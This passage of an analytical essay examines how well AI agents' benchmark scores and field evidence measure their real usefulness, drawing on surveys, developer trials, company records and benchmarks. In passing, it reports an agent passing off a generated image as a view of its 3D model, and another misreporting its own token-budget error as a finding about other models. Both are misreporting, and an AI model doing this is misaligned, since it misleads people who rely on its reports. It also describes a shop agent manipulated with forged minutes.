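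Claude Code's use by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence for the company's conclusion. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and the models improved over the same months.

### What the builders of deployed agents report

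Anthropic can't see what its customers do with Claude's output, such as whether an employee checks it before it goes out. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

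These builders gave their agents little freedom. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. Another investigates faults in a live computer system but can only write reports for engineers. The teams accepted these limits to make their systems more reliable. The short runs therefore show how much builders trusted their agents in 2025, and the agents may have been able to do more.

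The interviews also explain why records rarely show whether the agent succeeded. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money. Most builders (74%) rely on people to check the output, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own. Some teams kept an older model running alongside a newer one because they had found that switching could break an agent built around the older model, a problem they could not have predicted from the newer model's higher benchmark scores.

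The percentages are imprecise because respondents could skip any question. The 74% comes from only 31 replies, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent builders, and they kept only systems that had reached users. A company that tried an agent and abandoned it isn't among the 86, so the survey can't measure how often deployments fail. It also isn't surprising that 83% of the builders who had compared their agent with an alternative preferred the agent, since those who preferred the alternative had less reason to deploy an agent.

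### The tasks that users keep for themselves

Suppose the staff of a firm delegate 30 of every 100 tasks to an agent, and 90% of those succeed. The agent has completed 27 tasks. Nobody knows what it would have done with the other 70. If it had failed at all of them, its success rate over all 100 tasks would be 27%, and if it had completed them all, 97%. With $d$ for the share of tasks delegated, $s$ for the success rate on those, and $u$ for the unknown success rate on the rest, the overall rate is

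$$p = ds + (1-d)u = 0.27 + 0.7u.$$

More records of the same kind make the 90% figure more precise, but they don't narrow this range because they contain no information about $u$. A later study by Anthropic, for example, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but it includes only sessions that people chose to start.

The range narrows a little if we assume that users delegate the tasks that suit the agent best and judge this correctly on average. Then $u$ is at most 90%, and so is $p$. But this assumption may not hold, because people also keep tasks that are confidential or that they enjoy. The firm would learn more by picking 50 of the withheld tasks at random and having the agent try them. If it completed 20, $u$ would be about 40% and $p$ about 55%.

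Selection also distorts trends. Suppose the staff come to trust the agent and delegate 60 out of 100 tasks instead of 30, including harder ones, and the success rate drops from 90% to 80%. The agent now completes 48 tasks instead of 27, but a manager who looks only at the success rate would think it had got worse. The success rate can also rise without the agent improving, if users stop giving it the tasks it fails at.

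Some of the successes in ordinary logs also depend on human help that the logs don't show. The CRUX team recorded every time a person helped, but an ordinary log includes a correction only if the user typed it into the product. If a developer rewrites half the agent's code in a separate editor, the log may end the same way as if the code had needed no changes.

### Incident reports without a count of uses

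Twenty reports of agents deleting a live database would be alarming, but they wouldn't show how often this happens. If people had run 2 million sessions, the reports would amount to one deletion in 100,000 sessions. If only one deletion in ten became public, the actual total would be 200, or one in 10,000 sessions.

Most of those sessions may have carried no such risk because the agent had no access to a live database. If it had access in 5% of the sessions, the 200 deletions came from 100,000 sessions, a rate of one in 500. A company deciding whether to give an agent this access needs the rate for sessions with access, but can't calculate it from the reports.

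Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so reports about it could have doubled without any session becoming more dangerous. A popular agent also tends to have more reports than a little-used one that fails more often.

### What random access establishes

Even a complete record of use with every success marked wouldn't show whether the agent helped, because nobody knows how the same work would have gone without it. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because the two groups may already differ. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one software company, the developers who took up AI tools early were far more productive than their colleagues even before they did so.

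Random assignment evens out other differences between the groups, so with enough cases any sizeable gap in results must come from access to the agent. Participants may choose not to use the agent, so the gap measures the effect of being allowed to use it, and it applies to the people, tasks and tools in the trial. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned against assuming that the figure would hold for other tools or later dates.

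### METR's developer trials

METR's first trial had a very different result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

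The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown is a dated finding about tools from early 2025 and people who knew their code unusually well. The gap between users' impressions and their measured speed still matters, because much of the other evidence about agents comes from users' own reports. For example, some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues reported that their agents were ten times as fast as people.

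METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

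The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly reduce the saving a trial measures. A developer might have nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total by about half, from 38 hours to 19. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

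METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That is probably right, but it assumes that AI would have sped up the missing developers and tasks as much as the developers expected, or at least more than average. In the first trial, the developers' expectations were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

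Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they again rely on impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. The first trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown. Both results can be true, since the respondents were different people and value isn't the same as speed. But METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap, gave lower estimates than any other group.

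METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't select. It is also considering randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It would then matter less if developers held back particular tasks. But people who refuse to work without AI would be even harder to recruit, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect.

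### A trial that also tested understanding

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI help. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

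The students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a function was for. When both groups had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did little better, although it had started from more complete code. The agent users also reported understanding their code less well, but they still preferred the agent. A benchmark that graded only the first web page would not have measured how well the students understood their code or could add to it.

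Balepur and colleagues also report that among students whose first pages were equally good, the chatbot users did better at adding features. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because random assignment no longer balances the two groups. The agent affected the quality of the first page, so a chatbot user with an excellent page is probably a stronger programmer than an agent user with an equally good one.

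### Twice the pull requests at one company

The study by He and colleagues used one company's records, without randomisation. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for the tools without limits.

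By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Other changes at the company may have contributed to this increase, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the adopter's output has grown 1.5-fold and theirs 1.1-fold. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 gives an estimated AI effect of about 1.36-fold.

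Their main estimate from such comparisons is 1.46. Even this could be too high if developers tended to adopt AI when they took on busier projects. Other methods gave lower figures, including 42% for a simple average of the effect since adoption. That fell to between 14% and 18% when the researchers compared adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

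The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in newer code and a statistically uncertain 12% in code from before 2022. METR's first trial also took place in mature projects, so the age of the code may explain part of the difference between the two studies. However, the company's newer code also used more modern technology.

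The extra work still had to be reviewed, but the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not evidence about unnoticed faults or how hard the code will be to maintain.

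Other organisations may not share this problem to the same degree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

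### More code and few more releases

A merged pull request is only a step towards software that somebody can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted autocomplete, an agent that works alongside them and an agent that works on its own.

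| Output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's article on the study, developers say they can now do a day's work in minutes. That may be true of the coding, but a release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users.

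Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the output of the stage before and new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ the human effort, both starting at 1, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

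If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the code grows 2.8-fold, output rises by 24%, and unlimited code can't raise it by more than 26%. At that point, adding a reviewer raises output more than adding any amount of code.

The shrinking gains fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers estimated the elasticity from the same pattern it is supposed to explain. The extra code may also be less useful than the old code, or just longer. Some projects release software on a fixed schedule and may now put more into each release, so counting releases could understate the gain. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tools, and the study covers only public projects.

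The number of new apps has broadly risen since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers infer from ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four. More of the new apps have almost no users. They may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

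He and colleagues counted output only as far as the pull request, and at that stage the gains are still large in both studies. The company they studied and these developers may therefore have had much the same experience. Neither group measured the value of the additional code.

### People with agents and agents alone

All these studies measure people working with AI. Suppose a task takes a person $h$ minutes, the agent alone succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing it and checking its work take $c$ minutes. If the agent fails, the person notices and does the task by hand. The average time with the agent is then

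$$c + (1-p)h,$$

which is less than $h$ only if $c$ is less than $ph$.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person an hour, and the user does the failed ones by hand. If instructing the agent and checking its work take 10 minutes per task, the user's average time falls to 22 minutes. If they take 50 minutes, because the code is old and complicated, the average rises to 62 minutes, longer than doing the work without the agent. An agent that succeeds only half the time would still cut the average to 40 minutes for a user who can instruct it and check its work in 10.

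The agent's success rate alone is the same in the first two cases, so neither the saving nor the loss could confirm or refute it. Likewise, the slowdown METR measured didn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark scores were wrong, and the doubling at He's company doesn't show that the scores of that model's successors are right. The value of $p$ that matters to users also depends on what they will accept, and METR's study of maintainers found that they would reject about half of the code that passed a benchmark's tests. To connect the two kinds of result, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the agent alone, to people with it and to people without it, and grade all the work by the same standard.

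## Benchmarks built from real work, and whether scores predict field results

Records of ordinary use can also supply the tasks for a benchmark. An evaluator takes a task that people asked an agent to do and gives it to every agent with the same files and grading rule. Ideally, this combines the realism of field evidence with a benchmark's fair comparisons. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) derived 100 everyday tasks this way from 10,456,576 requests to personal AI assistants, whose users had agreed to share their records for research.

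### From ten million requests to a hundred tasks

Koc and colleagues used a program to sort the requests into clusters by similarity. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, rejected 17 clusters as incoherent and wrote a short scenario for each of the others. This method keeps the common kinds of request, including dull ones that a designer might not have thought of, but misses unusual requests and tasks that people never gave to an assistant.

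The score also doesn't reflect how common each kind of request is, because all 100 tasks have equal weight. Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of messages and 30% of travel plans, while agent B succeeds at 70% and 60%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, A scores 60% and B scores 65%. If 80% of what users want is messages, A succeeds at 78% of their requests and B at 68%. With $w_k$ for the share of requests of type $k$ and $p_k$ for an agent's success rate on them, the rate that users experience is

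$$r = \sum_k w_k p_k.$$

Anyone who knows the shares can correct the score. Outsiders can't, because Koc and colleagues can't release the requests, or even aggregate statistics about them, for privacy reasons.

The next step is to remove private data. In ShellBench, independent developers invented a workspace for each scenario, with emails, receipts, calendar exports, chat logs and saved web pages. The median workspace has 188 files, some of them out of date. Inventing the files protects users, but the mess reflects a developer's idea of a messy computer. An alternative is to clean real files, but Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspect that removing personal and proprietary details tends to simplify the material.

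Developers then freeze the workspace so that every agent finds the same evidence. This preserves any contradictions between documents but removes conversation with the client, who in real work would answer questions and change their mind. In all three benchmarks of paid work that Brand and Burnham compared, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. Leaving part of the environment unfrozen causes different problems. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, lets agents search the web, and about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for an agent that can look up what happened.

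Finally, the developers write grading rules, and they have to drop any task whose result they can't grade. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example from game design. Its developers would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is nothing to check the result against, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters. Real clients probably want a new game more often than a copy of an existing one.

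Alibaba filtered real work in a similar way to build RealReplicaBench, a set of online trading tasks. The Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 reports in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* that the team reduced about 1.6 million conversations with its agent for merchants to 200,000 workflows, and then to about 2,000 with high commercial value. Only 107 of those, about 5%, became tasks, because the team had to be able to reproduce each one and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

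### What ShellBench found

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five scaffolds, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level. One model couldn't run in one scaffold without modifications, which left 59 combinations and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of Astra's cost. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%. Across all combinations, agents passed 44.4% of attempts but passed all three attempts on only 28.2% of tasks.

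An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for the task. In one task, a user asks for a restaurant that suits four people and the names of the files that settled the questions of budget and timing. A saved web page lists one candidate as open, but an email confirms that it is closed for a private event. In 531 attempts, agents chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed 152 times. Another 331 attempts failed only because they didn't name the required files. Leaving out file names the user asked for is a real fault, but it received the same score of zero as choosing a closed restaurant.

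Agents broke at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of runs. In a task about freight charges, for example, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 broke a safety criterion, which is 9.9% of the correct runs and about 5% of all runs. A benchmark that graded only correctness would have counted these 2,589 runs as successes.

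The 15.7% isn't a rate of harmful acts, because agents can fail safety criteria by leaving something out. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires them to make sure somebody collects a child from school. An answer that never mentions the school fails it, and 79.5% of attempts failed. Koc and colleagues judge that agents can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks by not mentioning something. The benchmark also counted runs that left no files as both unsafe and unsuccessful if the task had safety criteria.

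GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks, although it was also one of the models under test. People checked 278 of its decisions on individual criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. This sample is small, but it suggests that the overall rate of safety failures could be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong, because the wrong passes and wrong fails largely offset each other. Out of 1,000 safety decisions, about 940 are passes and 60 are fails. At the error rates in the sample, about 34 of the passes and 25 of the fails would be wrong, so the true number of failures would be about 69.

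The researchers also have an interest in one of the scaffolds. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, and OpenClaw had the highest average of the five, at 45.23% compared with 45.22% for second place. The team also published scores recalculated without the criteria about naming sources and ignoring outdated information. In that version, OpenClaw drops to fourth and OpenAI's Codex rises from fourth to first. The differences in both versions are so small that neither ranking means much.

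### Why success rates differ so much between benchmarks

The best-known benchmark based on paid work is probably the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. At its launch, the best agent did acceptable work on under 3% of them. Results on this and similar benchmarks now vary widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
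| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects, mostly multimedia | People judge the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations | Experts prefer the agent's work or call it a tie | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' own finished projects in 55 fields | Checks against reference files and rubrics | Under 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest, GPT-5.5 in Codex (June 2026) |
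| RealReplicaBench | Online trading | Every check passes | 60.75%, Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) |
| ShellBench | Everyday requests | Every criterion passes | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |

A reader might conclude from GDPval alone that agents can do three quarters of professional work, but from the Remote Labor Index alone that they can do only a sixth. The models and dates differ, but progress can't explain the gap, because the 74% on GDPval belongs to one of the oldest models in the table.

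The kind of work explains much of the difference in scores. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of 3D design, video and audio, at which models are weaker. Its projects also took people longer, averaging 29 hours compared with seven for GDPval's tasks. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents do no worse on the index's longer projects than on its shorter ones, so length is probably not the reason for the low scores.

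Agents also score lower when they have to find the files they need among irrelevant ones. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the necessary files, while APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, includes irrelevant ones too. The best APEX-Agents score in February was 30%, even though its tasks take experts only about two hours. This low score is partly due to the developers revising the tasks to make them harder for models.

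Strict grading can give an agent a mediocre score even when its work is nearly perfect. In one RealReplicaBench task, a purchasing manager returns to about 300 unread emails. The agent has to find the cheapest suitable supplier among 20, label the winning quotation, flag three suspicious messages, draft a reply and set up a meeting. A program runs 23 groups of checks, and the agent scores zero if it makes a single error. An agent with a 98% chance of passing each group independently would pass the task only 63% of the time.

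Agents' Last Exam is hard partly because agents have to combine a command line with professional desktop software. GPT-5.5 in Codex gets 82% on Terminal-Bench, which uses only the command line. The average pass rate on the exam's hardest tier is below 1% across the common combinations of model and scaffold. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives a success rate of about one in four, presumably for all tiers. Scores on the same benchmark can be 1%, 25% or nearly 50%, so a quoted score means little without its tier.

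Scores also depend on the time, tools and money an agent is given. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. These limits seem to have caused some of their failures. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, found that 35.7% of failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos and empty folders, while 45.6% were below professional standard. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months therefore reflects both better models and better conditions.

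The human verdicts behind these figures may be less consistent than they seem. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, with three people judging each project. But agents failed almost every project when the index began, so two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would still have agreed about 94% of the time. The agreement rate on projects that at least one evaluator accepted would be more informative.

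### Comparing scores with results elsewhere

Researchers can't tell from a low score on one benchmark and a high score on another which is closer to what users would experience. To find out, they need to compare an agent's score with another judgement of its work, preferably of the same work, as METR did when it had maintainers review agents' code from SWE-bench Verified.

The Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison when it tried to replace its human evaluators. It built an automated judge that opens the agent's work and the freelancer's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers adjusted it to match the human verdicts on four older models, then applied it to two new ones:

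| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which agents are still bad at. An automated score can therefore rank agents well and still greatly exaggerate how much usable work they do, and in this case it became less accurate as the agents improved.

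Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's work. Its researcher Anson Ho first gave agents parts of his job, and they failed all of the tasks. His *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. Epoch then extended the trial to other staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it.

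This 65% is close to Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench, but the two figures measure different things. ShellBench's figure is the share of attempts that met every criterion, and by that rule Epoch's agents would have scored zero. The missing 35% could also matter more than the other 65%. For example, in a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

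Epoch's result also depends partly on which tasks it kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that agents can already do keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the remaining tasks can't show what share of Epoch's work agents could take over. The chart task is a small example of a score predicting a field result, since Epoch started using the agent once it met the standard.

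A later round tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's own index of benchmark performance. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. This result is consistent with the index, which compares models with one another. The best model available may still not be good enough for a particular job.

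### Time horizons and freelance work

METR's time horizon is easy to misread in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is nearly five hours, but that doesn't mean it would finish half of all five-hour freelance jobs. The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety found that this doesn't hold for the Remote Labor Index, where agents' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Current agents can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

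The two results are compatible. METR's horizon summarises a set of tasks on which difficulty rises with the time humans take, as it does in coding. The Center for AI Safety found that the same summary didn't work for a more varied set. A horizon also depends on what counts as success. In both of METR's studies of agents' code, reviewers accepted far less of the code than passed the tests.

The longest tasks in a set also limit the horizons an evaluator can measure. Once a model completes most of them, its horizon is clearly long, but the evaluator can't tell how long from the results. The evaluator then needs longer tasks and people to time on them, which becomes expensive when each task takes days.

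### A simulated business and a real shop

Andon Labs, which ran Project Vend with Anthropic, also built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and tries to make money over a long period. Vending-Bench can test whether an agent keeps track of its stock and cash. In Project Vend's real shop, much of the loss came from customers who talked the agent, Claudius, into discounts and wanted tungsten cubes. Profit in the simulation would predict profit in the shop only if the simulated customers put similar pressure on the agent.

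Real customers also differ, so no single simulated profit could have predicted Claudius's results both in Anthropic's offices and in the newsroom. An evaluator could instead vary how hard the simulated customers push and report how much pressure the agent withstands. A shop owner would still have to estimate how hard their own customers push.

Real data make a simulation more realistic only in the parts the data cover. *MerchantBench* (2026) uses 98,843 real product records to simulate a year of running an online shop. The records make the catalogue realistic but don't make the simulated customers more inventive. In 48 runs with eight models, agents did much worse than the human baseline.

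Tests on live websites avoid some of these problems. According to Neurohive's *ClawBench*, the best model completed only 33% of a set of everyday online tasks, such as booking flights and applying for jobs. Agents score 65% to 75% on older benchmarks that mostly use copies of websites. The tasks differ too, so measuring the effect of live websites alone would require running the same tasks on live sites and on copies of them. Results don't even carry over reliably from one benchmark to another. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that an agent that is reliable on open-ended reasoning may struggle with customer service, and vice versa.

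### Whether realistic benchmarks could replace field runs

Sun and colleagues come closest to the view that a good enough benchmark would make field runs unnecessary. They blame the gap between high benchmark scores and modest economic effects largely on poor evaluation. They called their benchmark a "last exam" partly because, in their view, an agent that passes should be ready for sustained work in the profession.

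Benchmarks can also incorporate discoveries from field runs. Now that a journalist has fooled a shop agent with forged board minutes, an evaluator can put forged minutes into a simulation and test every new agent with them. This costs less than another newsroom trial and allows a fair comparison. Developers are also protecting their tasks better. Sun and colleagues have published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to replace the public ones over time. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop, provides sample runs and the scoring code but withholds the simulation and every evaluation task so that nobody else can train an agent on them.

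The opposing argument is that every important benchmark becomes a target. Sun and colleagues themselves write that benchmarks set engineering goals and often determine which fields improve quickly. Hong and colleagues compare some models to a student taught to pass the SAT, an American university entrance test. Parsewave, which helped build ShellBench, has used the same review method to create training tasks for leading AI developers. Developers can train on such tasks even if the test items stay secret.

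Training on thousands of realistic errands may make an agent better at errands, in which case it deserves its higher score. But the score is misleading if it rises more than the agent's work improves. In the restaurant task, an agent that had learned to always name the relevant files could have raised the pass rate from 29% to 91% without choosing a better restaurant. Across ShellBench, leaving out the criteria about naming sources raises the models' scores by 3 to 17 points. A developer could gain many of those points by teaching a model to name its sources, and users who don't care about sources would notice little difference.

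Current evidence favors fresh field checks. The Center for AI Safety's judge matched people's verdicts on the models used to adjust it but failed to do so on the next ones, even though, as far as is known, nobody had trained those models to fool it. Deliberate training towards a benchmark could make the mismatch worse. These problems are a reason to check scores against field results regularly, but not to replace benchmarks with field runs. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful as they progress on benchmarks of paid work, mainly for help with separate tasks. They don't think even a near-perfect score would show that an agent could take over a whole job.

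### The data that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers need benchmark scores and field outcomes for the same agents, on tasks from the same population. They could take 2,000 real requests and turn a random half into frozen benchmark tasks. Randomly chosen agents would handle the other half for the people who made the requests. Reviewers would record whether each result was usable and how much work it took to correct. As a step in this direction, Koc and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers grade whole submissions and note what they had to check or fix before using them.

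Researchers could then test whether benchmark scores match success rates in the field, so that an agent scoring 60% satisfies about 60% of requests, and whether the scores rank agents in the right order. Scores could correlate highly with field results across all 12 ShellBench models without helping to predict which of the top three is best, because the models' scores range from 18.8% to 62.5% and almost any sensible test would put GPT-6 Luna below GPT-6 Astra. Confirming a true difference of 1.1 points in the field, about the gap between first and third place, would take roughly 30,000 requests for each agent.

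The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with models released after the benchmark became well known. If a newer agent that scores 70% is as useful as the earlier results predict, developers could rely on the benchmark and run field tests less often. If newer models score higher but users accept no more of their work, training has probably raised benchmark scores more than it has improved the work.

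Companies that both run agents and build benchmarks could most easily test whether benchmark scores predict field results. Alibaba has records of merchants using its agent and a benchmark made from those records. As 数字生命卡兹克 points out, merchants usually work with the agent, so more of their tasks succeed than the benchmark would suggest. Alibaba would therefore need to record the merchants' corrections. It would also need to assign requests to models at random, because merchants who pick their own model may give the strongest one their hardest tasks.
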